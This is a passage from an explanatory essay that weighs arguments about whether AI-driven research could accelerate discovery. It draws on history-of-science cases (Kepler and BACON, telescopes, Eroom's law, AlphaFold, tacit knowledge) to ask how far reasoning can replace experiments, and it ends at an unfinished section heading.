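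Hanson later extended this to research as a whole. In *The Age of Em*, he writes that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. He gives 15 such reasons in one paragraph, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites support these reasons less firmly than his wording suggests.

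Yudkowsky answered that all of Hanson's evidence comes from human brains, which stayed essentially the same throughout. Engelbart's tools did not improve the brains of the people using them, whereas an AI could rewrite its own algorithms. Yudkowsky also thinks that people are bad at pooling their thinking. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess against thousands of people who voted on each move. They played far better than the best of them could have alone, but they still lost. Unlike AI systems, they could not copy the skill of their strongest player. (Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading his opponents' online discussions, which makes the game weaker evidence.)

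Hanson's argument is strongest against the idea that one small team could suddenly outpace the rest of the world. It is weaker against automated research in general, because a company running the equivalent of millions of researchers could produce thousands of small insights itself. But thinking alone could not give the company the insights that come from many people using a tool in different circumstances.

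Hanson still thinks growth could accelerate suddenly. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he argues that single innovations rarely matter much, but a few changes in how innovations spread have mattered enormously. Farming economies doubled about every thousand years, and industrial ones about every 15. He expects another such jump within roughly 150 years, after which the economy would double in weeks or months. One possible cause he mentions is the direct transfer of brain states. Copying a trained AI model is close to that, so the acceleration he expects could owe more to copying than to better reasoning.

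### Kelly's reply: slow tests of the world

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. In *Thinkism* (2008), he argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading everything ever written about them, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which still run at their normal speed. Kelly accepts that AI would speed up science but denies that it would produce many discoveries within days.

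In a later essay, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that imaginative or persistent researchers often succeed where the smartest ones fail. The need for persistence is a weak argument against AI, since a program does not get bored or tired.

*Think Twice*, a reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get results sooner: make each experiment faster, make it more efficient, run many at once, or choose better ones. It suggests that a better reasoner might learn from ten experiments what another would need a thousand to find out. These numbers are only illustrative, but the example addresses a gap in Kelly's argument, which showed that experiments are necessary but not how many a discovery needs.

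Yudkowsky argues that fields differ in how much faster thinking would help. Astronomers and particle physicists spend much of their time waiting for instruments, so doubling their thinking speed might not speed up their work. Mathematicians are limited only by their own thinking, and AI has solved many open problems in mathematics since Yudkowsky made this argument. He judges which kind of field is more common by whether laboratories run at night. Most close, which he takes as a sign that researchers' thinking is the scarce resource, while telescopes and particle accelerators run whenever they can.

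The test is ambiguous for laboratories, because people there also do manual work. An empty laboratory shows that people are scarce, but their manual work may be as scarce as their thinking. For AI research, the test favours Kelly, because an AI company's chips, much like a telescope, keep running after the staff go home.

Yudkowsky expects a rational AI to put its effort into whatever is holding it back, including slow instruments. He concedes that building better instruments takes longer than writing better algorithms, so waiting for instruments could still limit an intelligence explosion.

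Kelly and Yudkowsky both discussed protein folding as a test case. Kelly quotes a scenario in which an AI works out how proteins fold within hours, orders custom proteins by email and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that if thinking alone could solve protein structure prediction, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow soon. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as experiments could determine them. It had learned from structures that experimenters had collected over decades, so its success shows how much can be learned from existing data. Molecular nanotechnology has not followed, but this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his scenario involves a general superintelligence, not a program that predicts structures.

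### Amodei's question: what does more intelligence add?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a position between these two in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much output one more worker or machine adds when everything else stays the same. Amodei wants to ask this about intelligence, and to find out which other inputs run short when intelligence is plentiful. He gives the example of an air force, which gains little from hiring more pilots once it has run out of planes.

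*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive guide to the essay, summarises the five limits that Amodei names:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machines take time to respond. In AI research, the equivalent is a training run that lasts three months.
- **The need for data.** Some questions need observations that nobody has made, and thinking cannot supply them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a much better reasoner could predict them only slightly further ahead.
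- **Constraints from people.** Laws, approvals and habits slow things down, and some processes cannot go ahead without people.
- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence gets around these. Davidson and Houlden include one such limit when they assume that returns fall to zero as software approaches its maximum efficiency.

Amodei expects these limits to constrain progress heavily at first. He thinks intelligence will make it possible to get around many of them over time, though never around physical laws. One reason for his optimism is the history of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More or better researchers might have seen this much sooner.

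*A Second Industrial Enlightenment* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. That would be about ten times the usual pace, which is far faster than Kelly suggests but well short of the scenario he mocks. Amodei's estimate is an informed guess, because nobody has measured the marginal return to intelligence across biology. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* also objects that he says little about how scientists organise and share knowledge, which may determine whether early gains lead to further ones.

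In the October 2024 essay, Amodei thought that AI would probably help create more powerful AI, but that the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. He made this forecast before AI was writing most of Anthropic's code.

### Simon's programs and Kepler's law

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, held that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving, a search through possibilities guided by rules of thumb, and that it needs no special genius. If so, a computer following such rules should be able to repeat famous discoveries. Simon spent years on programs that tested directly whether reasoning could do this. He, Pat Langley, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow described several in their 1987 book *Scientific Discovery*. The best known is a series called BACON.

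The program BACON searched columns of numbers for laws. If two quantities rose together, it calculated their ratio, and if one rose while the other fell, it calculated their product. It reported any result that stayed constant as a law. These rules are enough to find Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, *D*, to the time it takes to complete an orbit, *P*. The table uses modern values, with distances in multiples of the Earth's and times in years.

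| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*²/*P* | *D*³/*P*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| Saturn | 9.54 | 29.46 | 0.32 | 3.09 | 1.00 |

Distance and time rise together, so the program takes their ratio, *D*/*P*. The ratio falls as distance rises, so the program multiplies the ratio by distance and gets *D*²/*P*. That quantity rises as *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies these two as well. The result, *D*³/*P*², is the same for every planet.

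Critics replied that people had already done the hard part. David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter pointed out in 1992 that the program was given exactly the two quantities it needed. Kepler had to work out which quantities mattered, and spent years on other ideas, including a scheme that fitted the five regular solids between the planets' orbits. Astronomers also have to calculate a planet's average distance from the Sun from many observations, using a model that puts the Sun at the centre, so the program's data had already been processed.

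A 1990 experiment by Simon and Yulin Qin supports both sides. They gave 14 people the same two columns of numbers without saying what the numbers stood for, and four found the law. Finding it therefore took no genius, as Simon had said, once somebody else had chosen the variables and cleaned up the measurements.

Later programs took on more of the process. KEKADA, which Simon built with Deepak Kulkarni, retraced the biochemist Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea by proposing experiments and following up surprising results, though people still had to supply the results. Eurisko, another program of the period, used rules of thumb to invent new rules, and could also revise the rules it used for inventing. After a while it stopped finding useful changes. Yudkowsky attributes this to its low starting intelligence, which may be right, but Eurisko also shows that a program can improve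 itself for a while without starting an intelligence explosion.

Current AI systems choose many of their own variables and analyses, so the old criticism of BACON applies less to them. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* argues that they remain weaker at deciding what a surprising result means. In 2025 Kosmos, a system designed to do research autonomously, was accurate 85 percent of the time when analysing data but only 58 percent when interpreting findings as a whole. The essay compares this with the puzzle of Mercury, whose orbit drifts slightly from Newton's predictions. Astronomers had known about the drift for more than 50 years, and many suspected an unseen planet, before Einstein explained it by the curvature of spacetime. The evidence was therefore available long before anyone interpreted it correctly. Most physicists still wanted new observations, such as those of the 1919 solar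 eclipse, before they accepted his explanation.

### Which claim does each forecast need?

Arguments about reasoning and discovery often conflate three claims. The most modest is that existing data allow inferences nobody has drawn yet. CRISPR, AlphaFold and the orbit of Mercury all support this claim. But the gain is limited, because only so many useful inferences can be drawn from any fixed body of data.

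A stronger claim is that better reasoners need fewer experiments for each discovery. This gain could recur with every new question, so it matters more for a lasting acceleration. None of Kelly's examples refutes the claim, but neither BACON nor *That Alien Message* shows how many fewer experiments would be needed.

The most extreme claim is that discovery requires only reasoning and no experiments. This is true in mathematics and for occasional problems elsewhere, such as the correction for growing outputs that Reflection AI could derive with algebra. Kelly's examples refute it as a general claim about science, but Yudkowsky never made that claim.

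| Forecast | What it needs to be true |
|---|---|
| Good | Designing a better machine needs no experiments, or none that cause much delay |
| Yudkowsky's fastest scenario | Existing data hold many unused inferences, and a superintelligence needs far fewer experiments |
| Amodei on biology | Existing data hold unused inferences, and better reasoners need fewer or faster experiments |
| Eth and Davidson | AI can make do with fewer experiments, or make each one cheaper |
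| Davidson and Houlden | Extra thinking can replace some experiments |
| AI Futures Project | Better research taste gets more from each experiment |
| Tadepalli | Experiments never become the main limit |
| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | None of the three, if better chips supply enough extra experiments |
| Cunningham and colleagues | None of the three, since they estimate AI's contribution from reported speed-ups |
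| Erdil and Barnett | Thinking replaces experiments only with difficulty |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Thinking cannot replace experience from real use |

In Davidson and Houlden's equation, if labour and experimental compute count equally, a company that halves its experiments needs twice as much thinking to keep up the same research effort, and one that runs a hundredth as many needs a hundred times as much. Thinking can therefore replace most experiments in their model. But with no experiments, research effort is zero however much thinking the company does, so the model rules out discovery by reasoning alone.

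Forecasts about science as a whole rest on stronger assumptions than forecasts about AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. For that to happen, reasoning would have to replace some experiments, or speed them up, in medicine and engineering too, where tests involve patients, living cells and physical prototypes. Kelly's objection is weaker for AI research, whose experiments run on computers and need less computing power as algorithms improve.

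## What did instruments and experiments contribute to past discoveries?

Kelly's claim that even brilliant physicists would learn nothing new about particles without a collider is part of a longer debate about what moves science forward. In the 1980s and 1990s, several historians and philosophers argued that new instruments had often come before new theories. They were responding to popular histories of physics, which tend to follow the theories, from Newton to Einstein. If these historians and philosophers were right, even a large number of automated thinkers might make discoveries only as fast as somebody could build new ways to observe and test.

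### The case that instruments lead

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, argued in *The Science/Technology Relationship* (1984) that new fields of research often grew out of the craft of making instruments, and theory followed. The telescope fits this account. A Dutch spectacle maker applied for a patent on one in 1608, before anyone had a good theory of how it worked. Galileo built better ones and by early 1610 had used them to find four moons orbiting Jupiter. Nobody had predicted these moons, and astronomers could have watched the sky with the naked eye for centuries more without noticing them.

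More thinking can't always make up for a missing instrument. Before the telescope appeared in 1608, no amount of thinking about naked-eye observations would have revealed Jupiter's moons. Davidson and Houlden's equation includes experiments, but it lets a company make up for running fewer of them by thinking more.

Radio astronomy began in a similar way. In the 1930s Karl Jansky of Bell Laboratories was looking for the source of interference on radio telephone links and found that some of it came from beyond the Earth. By the early 1950s, according to *Pathway to the Square Kilometre Array* (2013), astronomers had detected radio waves from the Milky Way, the Sun and very distant galaxies, but had no accepted theory to explain them. Kellermann (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, credits the field with eight Nobel Prize winners and observes that the designers of big telescopes did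 not predict what their telescopes would become known for. He was arguing for flexible new telescopes, so he had a reason to stress surprises. But if he is right, even a very good reasoner would struggle to say in advance which instrument to build.

The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote in *Representing and Intervening* (1983) that experiment has "a life of its own", though he did not mean that it always comes before theory. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel noticed that some of the coloured filters he used to observe the Sun let through more heat than others. He moved a thermometer along a spectrum and found the strongest heating just beyond the red end, where he could see no light. No theory had led him to look there. In other cases, such as CRISPR, scientists had the observation but lacked the reasoning to explain it. Robert Brown described the constant jiggling of tiny particles in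 water in the 1820s, but physicists had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's in 1905.

Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) traces the history of particle physics instruments through most of the twentieth century. One group of physicists built devices that made pictures, such as the cloud chamber, in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail of droplets. They might accept a discovery based on one clear photograph. Another group built electronic counters, which register that a particle has passed, and drew conclusions from statistics on many events. Each group trained its own students, and both traditions survived big changes in theory. Galison concluded that theory, experiment and instruments each have their own history, and that a break in one need not coincide with a break in the others. This is a problem for any forecast that assumes one permanent bottleneck, because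 the scarce input may change from decade to decade.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg compared instruments to the capital goods of an industry, such as machine tools, in *Scientific Instrumentation and University Research* (1992). He was interested in how they spread from physicists, who built them to answer their own questions, to chemists and later to biologists and doctors. Methods of analysis spread too. Georgetown University's *Methods migration as vanguards to interdisciplinarity* gives the example of the sample survey, which came from statistics and in 1940 provided the first sound estimates of American unemployment.

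In *Discovery tools* (2026), Alexander Krauss, a researcher at the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, looked at ten tools that scientists used especially often to make Nobel-winning discoveries. Six cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, and none of the first versions cost more than $10,000.

| Tool | Year | Cost of the first version (2025 dollars) | Later uses |
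|---|---|---|---|
| Particle accelerator | 1929 | About 470 | Physics, drug development, cancer treatment |
| Electron microscope | 1933 | About 2,800 | Microorganisms, crystals, nanoparticles |
| Nuclear magnetic resonance | 1946 | About 7,400 | Protein structures, drugs, body scans |
| Maser, forerunner of the laser | 1954 | About 5,900 | DNA sequencing, fibre optics, surgery |
| PCR, which copies DNA | 1985 | A few hundred at most | Diagnosis, genetics, identifying fossils |

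These figures appear to cover mainly materials, not salaries or the well-equipped laboratories where the inventors worked. Later versions also cost far more. Ernest Lawrence's larger accelerators cost about a hundred times as much as his first. LIGO, the pair of detectors that first picked up gravitational waves in 2015, cost more than a billion dollars and can register a change in distance of a ten-thousandth of a proton's width. *Big and Small* (2010) plots Nobel-winning discoveries in astronomy against the scale of the equipment and finds that large facilities have become more important. However, it covers only ten discoveries and rates their scale subjectively. A new way of observing can therefore start on a laboratory bench, but the later discoveries may need a large facility.

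### What counts of major discoveries can show

Price, Hacking and Galison chose their cases, so a sceptic could choose others. To avoid this problem, Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, took all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, including those in economics, and added 228 from seven textbooks that list the hundred greatest scientists. For each of the 761, he used the main publication to record which of four things the work involved: observation, an experiment, a test of a hypothesis, and a sophisticated method or instrument.

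Observation was involved in 94 percent of the discoveries, a hypothesis test in 81 percent and an experiment in 75 percent. The 6 percent made without observation were also made without experiment. All of the discoveries involved a sophisticated method or instrument, so Krauss concludes that such tools are necessary for discovery in modern science.

That conclusion is partly true by definition, because Krauss counts mathematics and statistics as methods. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no observation or experiment, yet Krauss counts it as a discovery made with a sophisticated method. The 94 percent figure is more informative, because it means that nearly all major discoveries drew on observations of the world.

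Krauss classifies 149 of the 533 Nobel-winning discoveries, or 28 percent, as methods or instruments themselves. AcademicJobs' *Nature study tools drive science discoveries and predict breakthroughs*, a summary of a related study by Krauss, reports that in another 25 percent the discoverers invented the tool they used, and in 47 percent they adopted someone else's. It also reports that 51 percent of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool, compared with an average gap of about 30 years in the nineteenth century. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss finds that scientists reported an element of luck in about one in six major discoveries. These discoveries usually came soon after a new tool, and he argues that other researchers with the same tool could have made them.

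A list of successful discoveries cannot show how much tools contributed to them. It leaves out the instruments that led to no discoveries, and the questions for which scientists had every tool they needed but no good idea. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary research. If 90 percent of both great discoveries and forgettable papers used a recent tool, then using one does not explain what made the discoveries great.

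In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) trained a classifier to identify papers whose main contribution is a new method and applied it to more than three million articles. These papers made up 30 to 50 percent of articles at every citation level, from the top 1 percent to the bottom 1 percent. By this rough comparison, a new method does not guarantee influence, and most new methods probably matter little.

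The share of methods papers rose from about 20 percent in 1980 to 40 percent in 2019. Among the most cited papers, it rose by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988 and by 3.42 points a year between 1988 and 1991. Krauss and colleagues attribute this mainly to cheap computers and the growth of large data sets. The timing fits, but a text classifier may also pick up changes in how researchers describe their work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that steady progress took more and more researchers over the same decades. More new methods evidently did not stop ideas from getting harder to find, although progress might have been slower without them.

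When a discovery soon follows a new tool, there are two possible explanations. The tool may have revealed something nobody expected, as Jansky's antenna did, or scientists may have built it to look for something that theory already predicted. LIGO fits the second explanation. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists designed LIGO to find them, which it did in the same year that its upgraded detectors began observing.

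### Discoveries that began with theory

General relativity is the most famous example of a discovery made mainly by reasoning, but it also relied on earlier experiments. Einstein did no experiments for it himself. He started in 1907 from the thought that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. This leads to a theory of gravity only if all objects fall equally fast, whatever their material, which the physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in 20 million by 1890. Einstein also built on special relativity, which came out of a theory of electricity and magnetism based on decades of laboratory work.

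Old measurements of Mercury's orbit helped Einstein choose between versions of general relativity without a new experiment. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso used a draft of the theory to calculate the part of the orbit's drift that Newton's laws could not explain. They got 18 arcseconds per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but astronomers had published measurements decades earlier that gave about 43. Einstein later listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning the draft. The final theory, in November 1915, gave 43.

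Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron went further beyond what anyone had seen. In 1928 he found an equation for the electron that was consistent with both quantum mechanics and special relativity. Physicists had good reason to trust it, because it produced the electron's spin and magnetic strength, which they had already inferred from the light that atoms emit. But it also had solutions with negative energy, which seemed to make no sense. Dirac first linked these solutions to protons. Other physicists pointed out that the particle involved would need the same mass as the electron, and in 1931 he predicted a new particle with that mass and a positive charge.

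Carl Anderson photographed a positron in a cloud chamber the following year while studying cosmic rays. Dirac's prediction had not guided him. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025), which sorts Nobel-winning discoveries by whether observation or theory came first, describes others in which the theory existed beforehand but played no part in the experiment. Anderson would presumably have found the particle without Dirac's equation, which explained what the particle was but did not lead to its being observed sooner. In 1933, Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini connected the particle to Dirac's theory using a cloud chamber that took a photograph only when electronic counters detected a particle. This design combined Galison's two traditions.

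Krauss's figures seem to understate how much theorists depend on instruments. He counts only the work reported in the discovery paper, so he lists the structure of DNA and Einstein's 1905 work on light as discoveries made without an experiment. But James Watson and Francis Crick relied on Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images, and Einstein used other physicists' measurements of the electrons that light knocks out of metal. Many automated theorists could search existing experimental results for more discoveries that need no new experiment, but they would use up the best opportunities unless experimenters kept adding results.

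### Losing scientists and losing buildings

The best way to learn what an input contributes to research would be to remove it and observe the effect, and events in Germany came close to such an experiment. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, so some university departments lost many of their staff while others lost none. During the Second World War, Allied bombs destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. Neither loss had much to do with how promising a department's research was, so later differences in output probably reflect the losses themselves.

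Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the two. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter as much, and the effect did not last. (A standard deviation measures how widely output typically varies.)

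This is good evidence that people can matter more than equipment, and against the view that instruments alone set the pace. But it does not show that reasoning matters more than experiment, because a scientist who emigrates takes away hands-on skill and contacts as well as ideas. Damage to a building is also a crude measure of lost instruments, especially in mathematics departments, which hardly need any. Laboratories also now depend on much more expensive equipment than they did then.

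Recovery probably differed because a university could rebuild a laboratory with money and a few years' work, but could not easily replace a leading scientist, whose presence had also attracted other good ones. The reverse could be true for an AI company with automated researchers, which could copy its best researcher in minutes but would need years to get new chips.

### Wings, propellers and the size of a test

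Engineers often have to build things before there is a theory to guide them. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Their formula multiplied the wing's area, the square of the airspeed, a number for the wing's shape and a constant for the pressure of moving air. Engineers had long used 0.005 for the constant, in pounds, feet and miles per hour, but the brothers worked out from their own flights that it should be about 0.0033. Correcting the constant alone would have cut the calculated lift by a third. The rest of the shortfall came mostly from the number for the wing's shape, which they had taken from a table made for a different wing.

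In the autumn of 1901, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel from a wooden box about six feet long, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bicycle spokes. In about two months they tested up to 200 small model wings. Until then, trying a new wing had meant building a glider and taking it to the coast of North Carolina, which they managed once a year. Their 1902 glider performed much as they had calculated, and they flew with an engine in December 1903. They needed experiments to find the right wing shape, but their main advance also took clever thinking, because they had to work out how to replace a slow experiment with a quick one.

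Small wind tunnels also misled aircraft designers. Air flows differently around a wing a few inches long than around a full-size one, and thin wings do best at the smaller size. Designers therefore kept to thin wings until the First World War, when German engineers found that thicker ones worked better on real aircraft. In the 1920s the American government's aeronautics laboratory solved the problem with a tunnel full of compressed air, in which a small model behaves much like a large wing. AI researchers face the same difficulty when a new optimizer works better on small models than on large ones.

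*What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), by the aeronautical engineer and historian Walter Vincenti, describes William Durand and Everett Lesley's study of propellers at Stanford between 1916 and 1926. Theory could not predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for designers, so Durand and Lesley changed one feature of the propeller's shape at a time and measured the result. This method gave designers reliable charts but did not explain why one propeller was better than another.

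They still used theory to avoid needless tests. For a propeller of a given shape, efficiency depends on the aircraft's speed and the propeller's rotation rate and diameter. Testing every combination of ten values of each would take 1,000 tests. But physical reasoning shows that, to a good approximation, efficiency depends only on the speed divided by the product of rotation rate and diameter, so ten tests at different values of this ratio are enough. Theory could not replace the experiments, but it could reduce their number by 99 percent. This is a real case of the kind of saving that *Think Twice* describes hypothetically.

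Vincenti also describes a wing that engineers adopted without understanding it. In 1937 an inventor named David Davis offered an aircraft company a wing profile. It did so well in the wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology that the staff suspected a mistake and checked their equipment. The company used the profile on the B-24 bomber. It remains doubtful whether the profile gave the full-size aircraft much of an advantage, because small irregularities in a real wing's surface can spoil the smooth flow seen over a polished model.

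### Cheaper experiments and fewer new drugs

Drug research is the best-known case in which making experiments much cheaper did not speed up discovery, which suggests that a shortage of experiments was not the main limit. Jack Scannell and colleagues showed in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. Over 60 years it fell about 80-fold. They called the trend "Eroom's law", after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

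Over the same period, many individual steps in drug discovery became much more productive. According to estimates collected by Scannell and colleagues, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. The cost of screening a collection of molecules against a protein fell about tenfold from the mid-1990s. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s.

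Amdahl's law explains part of this. Suppose finding a candidate molecule makes up a third of the cost of a drug, and trials in patients make up most of the rest. Even if the search became free, the total cost would fall by only a third. But that would still be an improvement, and productivity actually declined steeply, so something else must have been getting worse.

Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes. First, new drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good old ones. They compared this to a pop group having to be better than the Beatles when all the Beatles' records are free. Second, regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal. Third, companies tended to add staff and money whenever research was going well. Fourth, the industry put too much faith in brute force, expecting that a molecule that acted strongly on one chosen protein would make a good medicine.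 They gave less weight to the idea that chemists had used up the easy molecules.

Some causes of the decline apply to AI research more than others. A company does not need a regulator's approval to test a new optimizer, so the part of the decline caused by regulation may not carry over. Competition from old drugs has a closer parallel in AI, because a new method has to beat a baseline that earlier researchers have already improved. Brute force is the most relevant cause, because it concerns what researchers can learn from an experiment.

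Scannell and Jim Bosley developed this point in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016). They modelled drug discovery as a search using imperfect tests, and measured a test's quality by the correlation between its results and how well molecules work in patients. In their model, a change of 0.1 in this correlation could matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules tested. If companies had moved from slow tests on living animals to quick tests on isolated proteins that predicted results in patients slightly less well, the lost accuracy could have cancelled out an enormous gain in speed. Scannell and Bosley offer this as a plausible explanation, since nobody has good measurements of how well past tests predicted success.

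David Swinney and Jason Anthony examined new drugs approved between 1999 and 2008 in *How Were New Medicines Discovered?* (2011). Of the 50 small-molecule drugs that worked in a new way, researchers had found 28 by looking for useful effects in cells or animals, and 17 by starting from a chosen protein. Swinney and Anthony did not know how much effort companies had put into each approach, so we can't tell from these counts which was more efficient. Drug approvals per dollar stopped falling around 2010 and then recovered somewhat. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues attributed this partly to better evidence, especially from genetics, about which proteins to target. If they are right, cheap sequencing eventually helped, once researchers used it to choose better experiments.

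### AlphaFold and the archive behind it

AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case of prediction taking over work that used to require an experiment. Determining a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months or years, and may involve growing crystals of the protein and scattering X-rays off them. AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure within minutes or hours. Google DeepMind and its partners have published more than 200 million predicted structures, about a thousand times as many as experimenters had determined in half a century.

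AlphaFold could predict protein shapes because of two older collections of data. One was the Protein Data Bank, which started with seven structures in 1971 and held about 170,000 by 2020. Its managers estimated that redoing the experiments would cost roughly $100,000 per structure, or some $17 billion in total. The other was the huge number of protein sequences made available by cheap DNA sequencing. When two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often goes together with a compensating mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins from many species gives clues about their shape. Sequencing had done little for drug approvals by 2010, but it gave AlphaFold one of its main sources of information, an unplanned benefit of the kind Rosenberg described.

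Experiments are still needed to check the protein structures that AlphaFold predicts. In *AlphaFold Predictions Are Valuable Hypotheses* (2024), Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with new crystal data. About 10 percent of even its highest-confidence predictions contained substantial errors. They concluded that the predictions speed up experimental work without replacing it, because a good first guess makes X-ray data much easier to interpret. AlphaFold also does not explain why proteins fold as they do, as King's College London's *The age of AI Sci* points out, though a biologist who only needs the structure may not need that explanation.

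Predicting protein structures faster speeds up new medicines only if the later steps keep pace. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They place AlphaFold among the aids to design, and warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time. Their formula, however, multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so if AI made design ten times as productive and nothing else changed, research as a whole would become ten times as productive. The history of drug research suggests that a gain at one stage can shrink or disappear by the end of the process.

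Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in 2025 that designing a drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. AlphaFold makes this more plausible for designing a molecule, but trials in people take up much of the ten years. No archive of past trials yet allows a program to predict trial results as reliably as AlphaFold, trained on the Protein Data Bank, predicts protein structures.

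### Is computing power a laboratory instrument?

Georgescu and Narayanamurti argue in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that science cannot be separated from the technology that makes it possible, whether that is a nineteenth-century microscope or a modern supercomputer. On this view, the chips that an AI company uses for experiments are its main instrument. Engineers designed graphics chips for video games and AI researchers later adopted them, which is a typical history for an instrument. Like a large telescope, a large cluster shows researchers things that a small one cannot, such as whether a method still works in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

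Software experiments can be faster than most laboratory experiments, and they are easier to copy and measure. A small training run may take minutes or hours, while a drug trial takes years. A second telescope costs about as much as the first, but a researcher can copy a software experiment for nothing and run a hundred variations at once if enough chips are available. Researchers can also record every number inside the model during the run. Skill in handling equipment, which is hard to teach in writing, matters less when the whole setup is a file, though it still matters for the largest runs.

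Small tests are also cheap, so an AI company can screen many ideas on the smallest models in its scaling ladder and keep the expensive tests for the best of them, much as the Wrights did with their model wings. A small model is usually a closer stand-in for a large one than a mouse is for a patient, since both models are the same kind of system and researchers can check one against the other. Like Durand and Lesley's ratio, a scaling ladder lets researchers apply the results of small tests to large designs. But the ratio follows from physics, while AI researchers fit their curves to earlier runs and cannot be sure that the curves will hold for larger models.

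The comparison also fails because AI research can improve its own instrument. A better training algorithm allows the same chips to train more models of a given ability, whereas finding a new moon does not enlarge the telescope. How much this helps depends on how large a test has to be. If a test only needs a model of some fixed ability, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of tests a company can run on its chips. But if a test is informative only when it uses at least 1 percent of the compute of the final training run, and both the stock of chips and the size of that run stay fixed, more efficient algorithms do not increase the number of tests the company can run.

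## How much research know-how can be written down?

A company with enough chips still needs researchers who know how to set up a large run, what to do when it fails and when to trust the result. They learn much of this from colleagues rather than from papers. The need for this know-how would hold back automated researchers only if AI systems could not learn it too.

### Bicycles and light bulbs

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright. The radius of the curve has to be about *v*²/(*g* tan *θ*), where *v* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *θ* the angle of lean.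 At five metres per second and a lean of one degree, that is 146 metres. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

Polanyi also watched a Hungarian factory use an imported machine for blowing light bulbs. For a year it failed to produce a single flawless bulb, though an identical machine worked well in Germany. The German operators evidently had know-how that did not come with the machine.

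Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied physicists since the early 1970s, thinks that Polanyi made tacit knowledge sound more mysterious than it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Scientists can in principle describe this too, as Polanyi's formula shows, but nobody gains the skill by reading the description. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and includes a sense of which ideas deserve attention. Collins sees no way to make it explicit, but does not rule out that someone will find one.

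All three kinds feel the same to a learner, who has to spend time with people who already have the knowledge. So a study showing that scientists learned through personal contact doesn't show which kind they were missing. This matters for forecasts because an AI system could acquire some kinds much more easily than others.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

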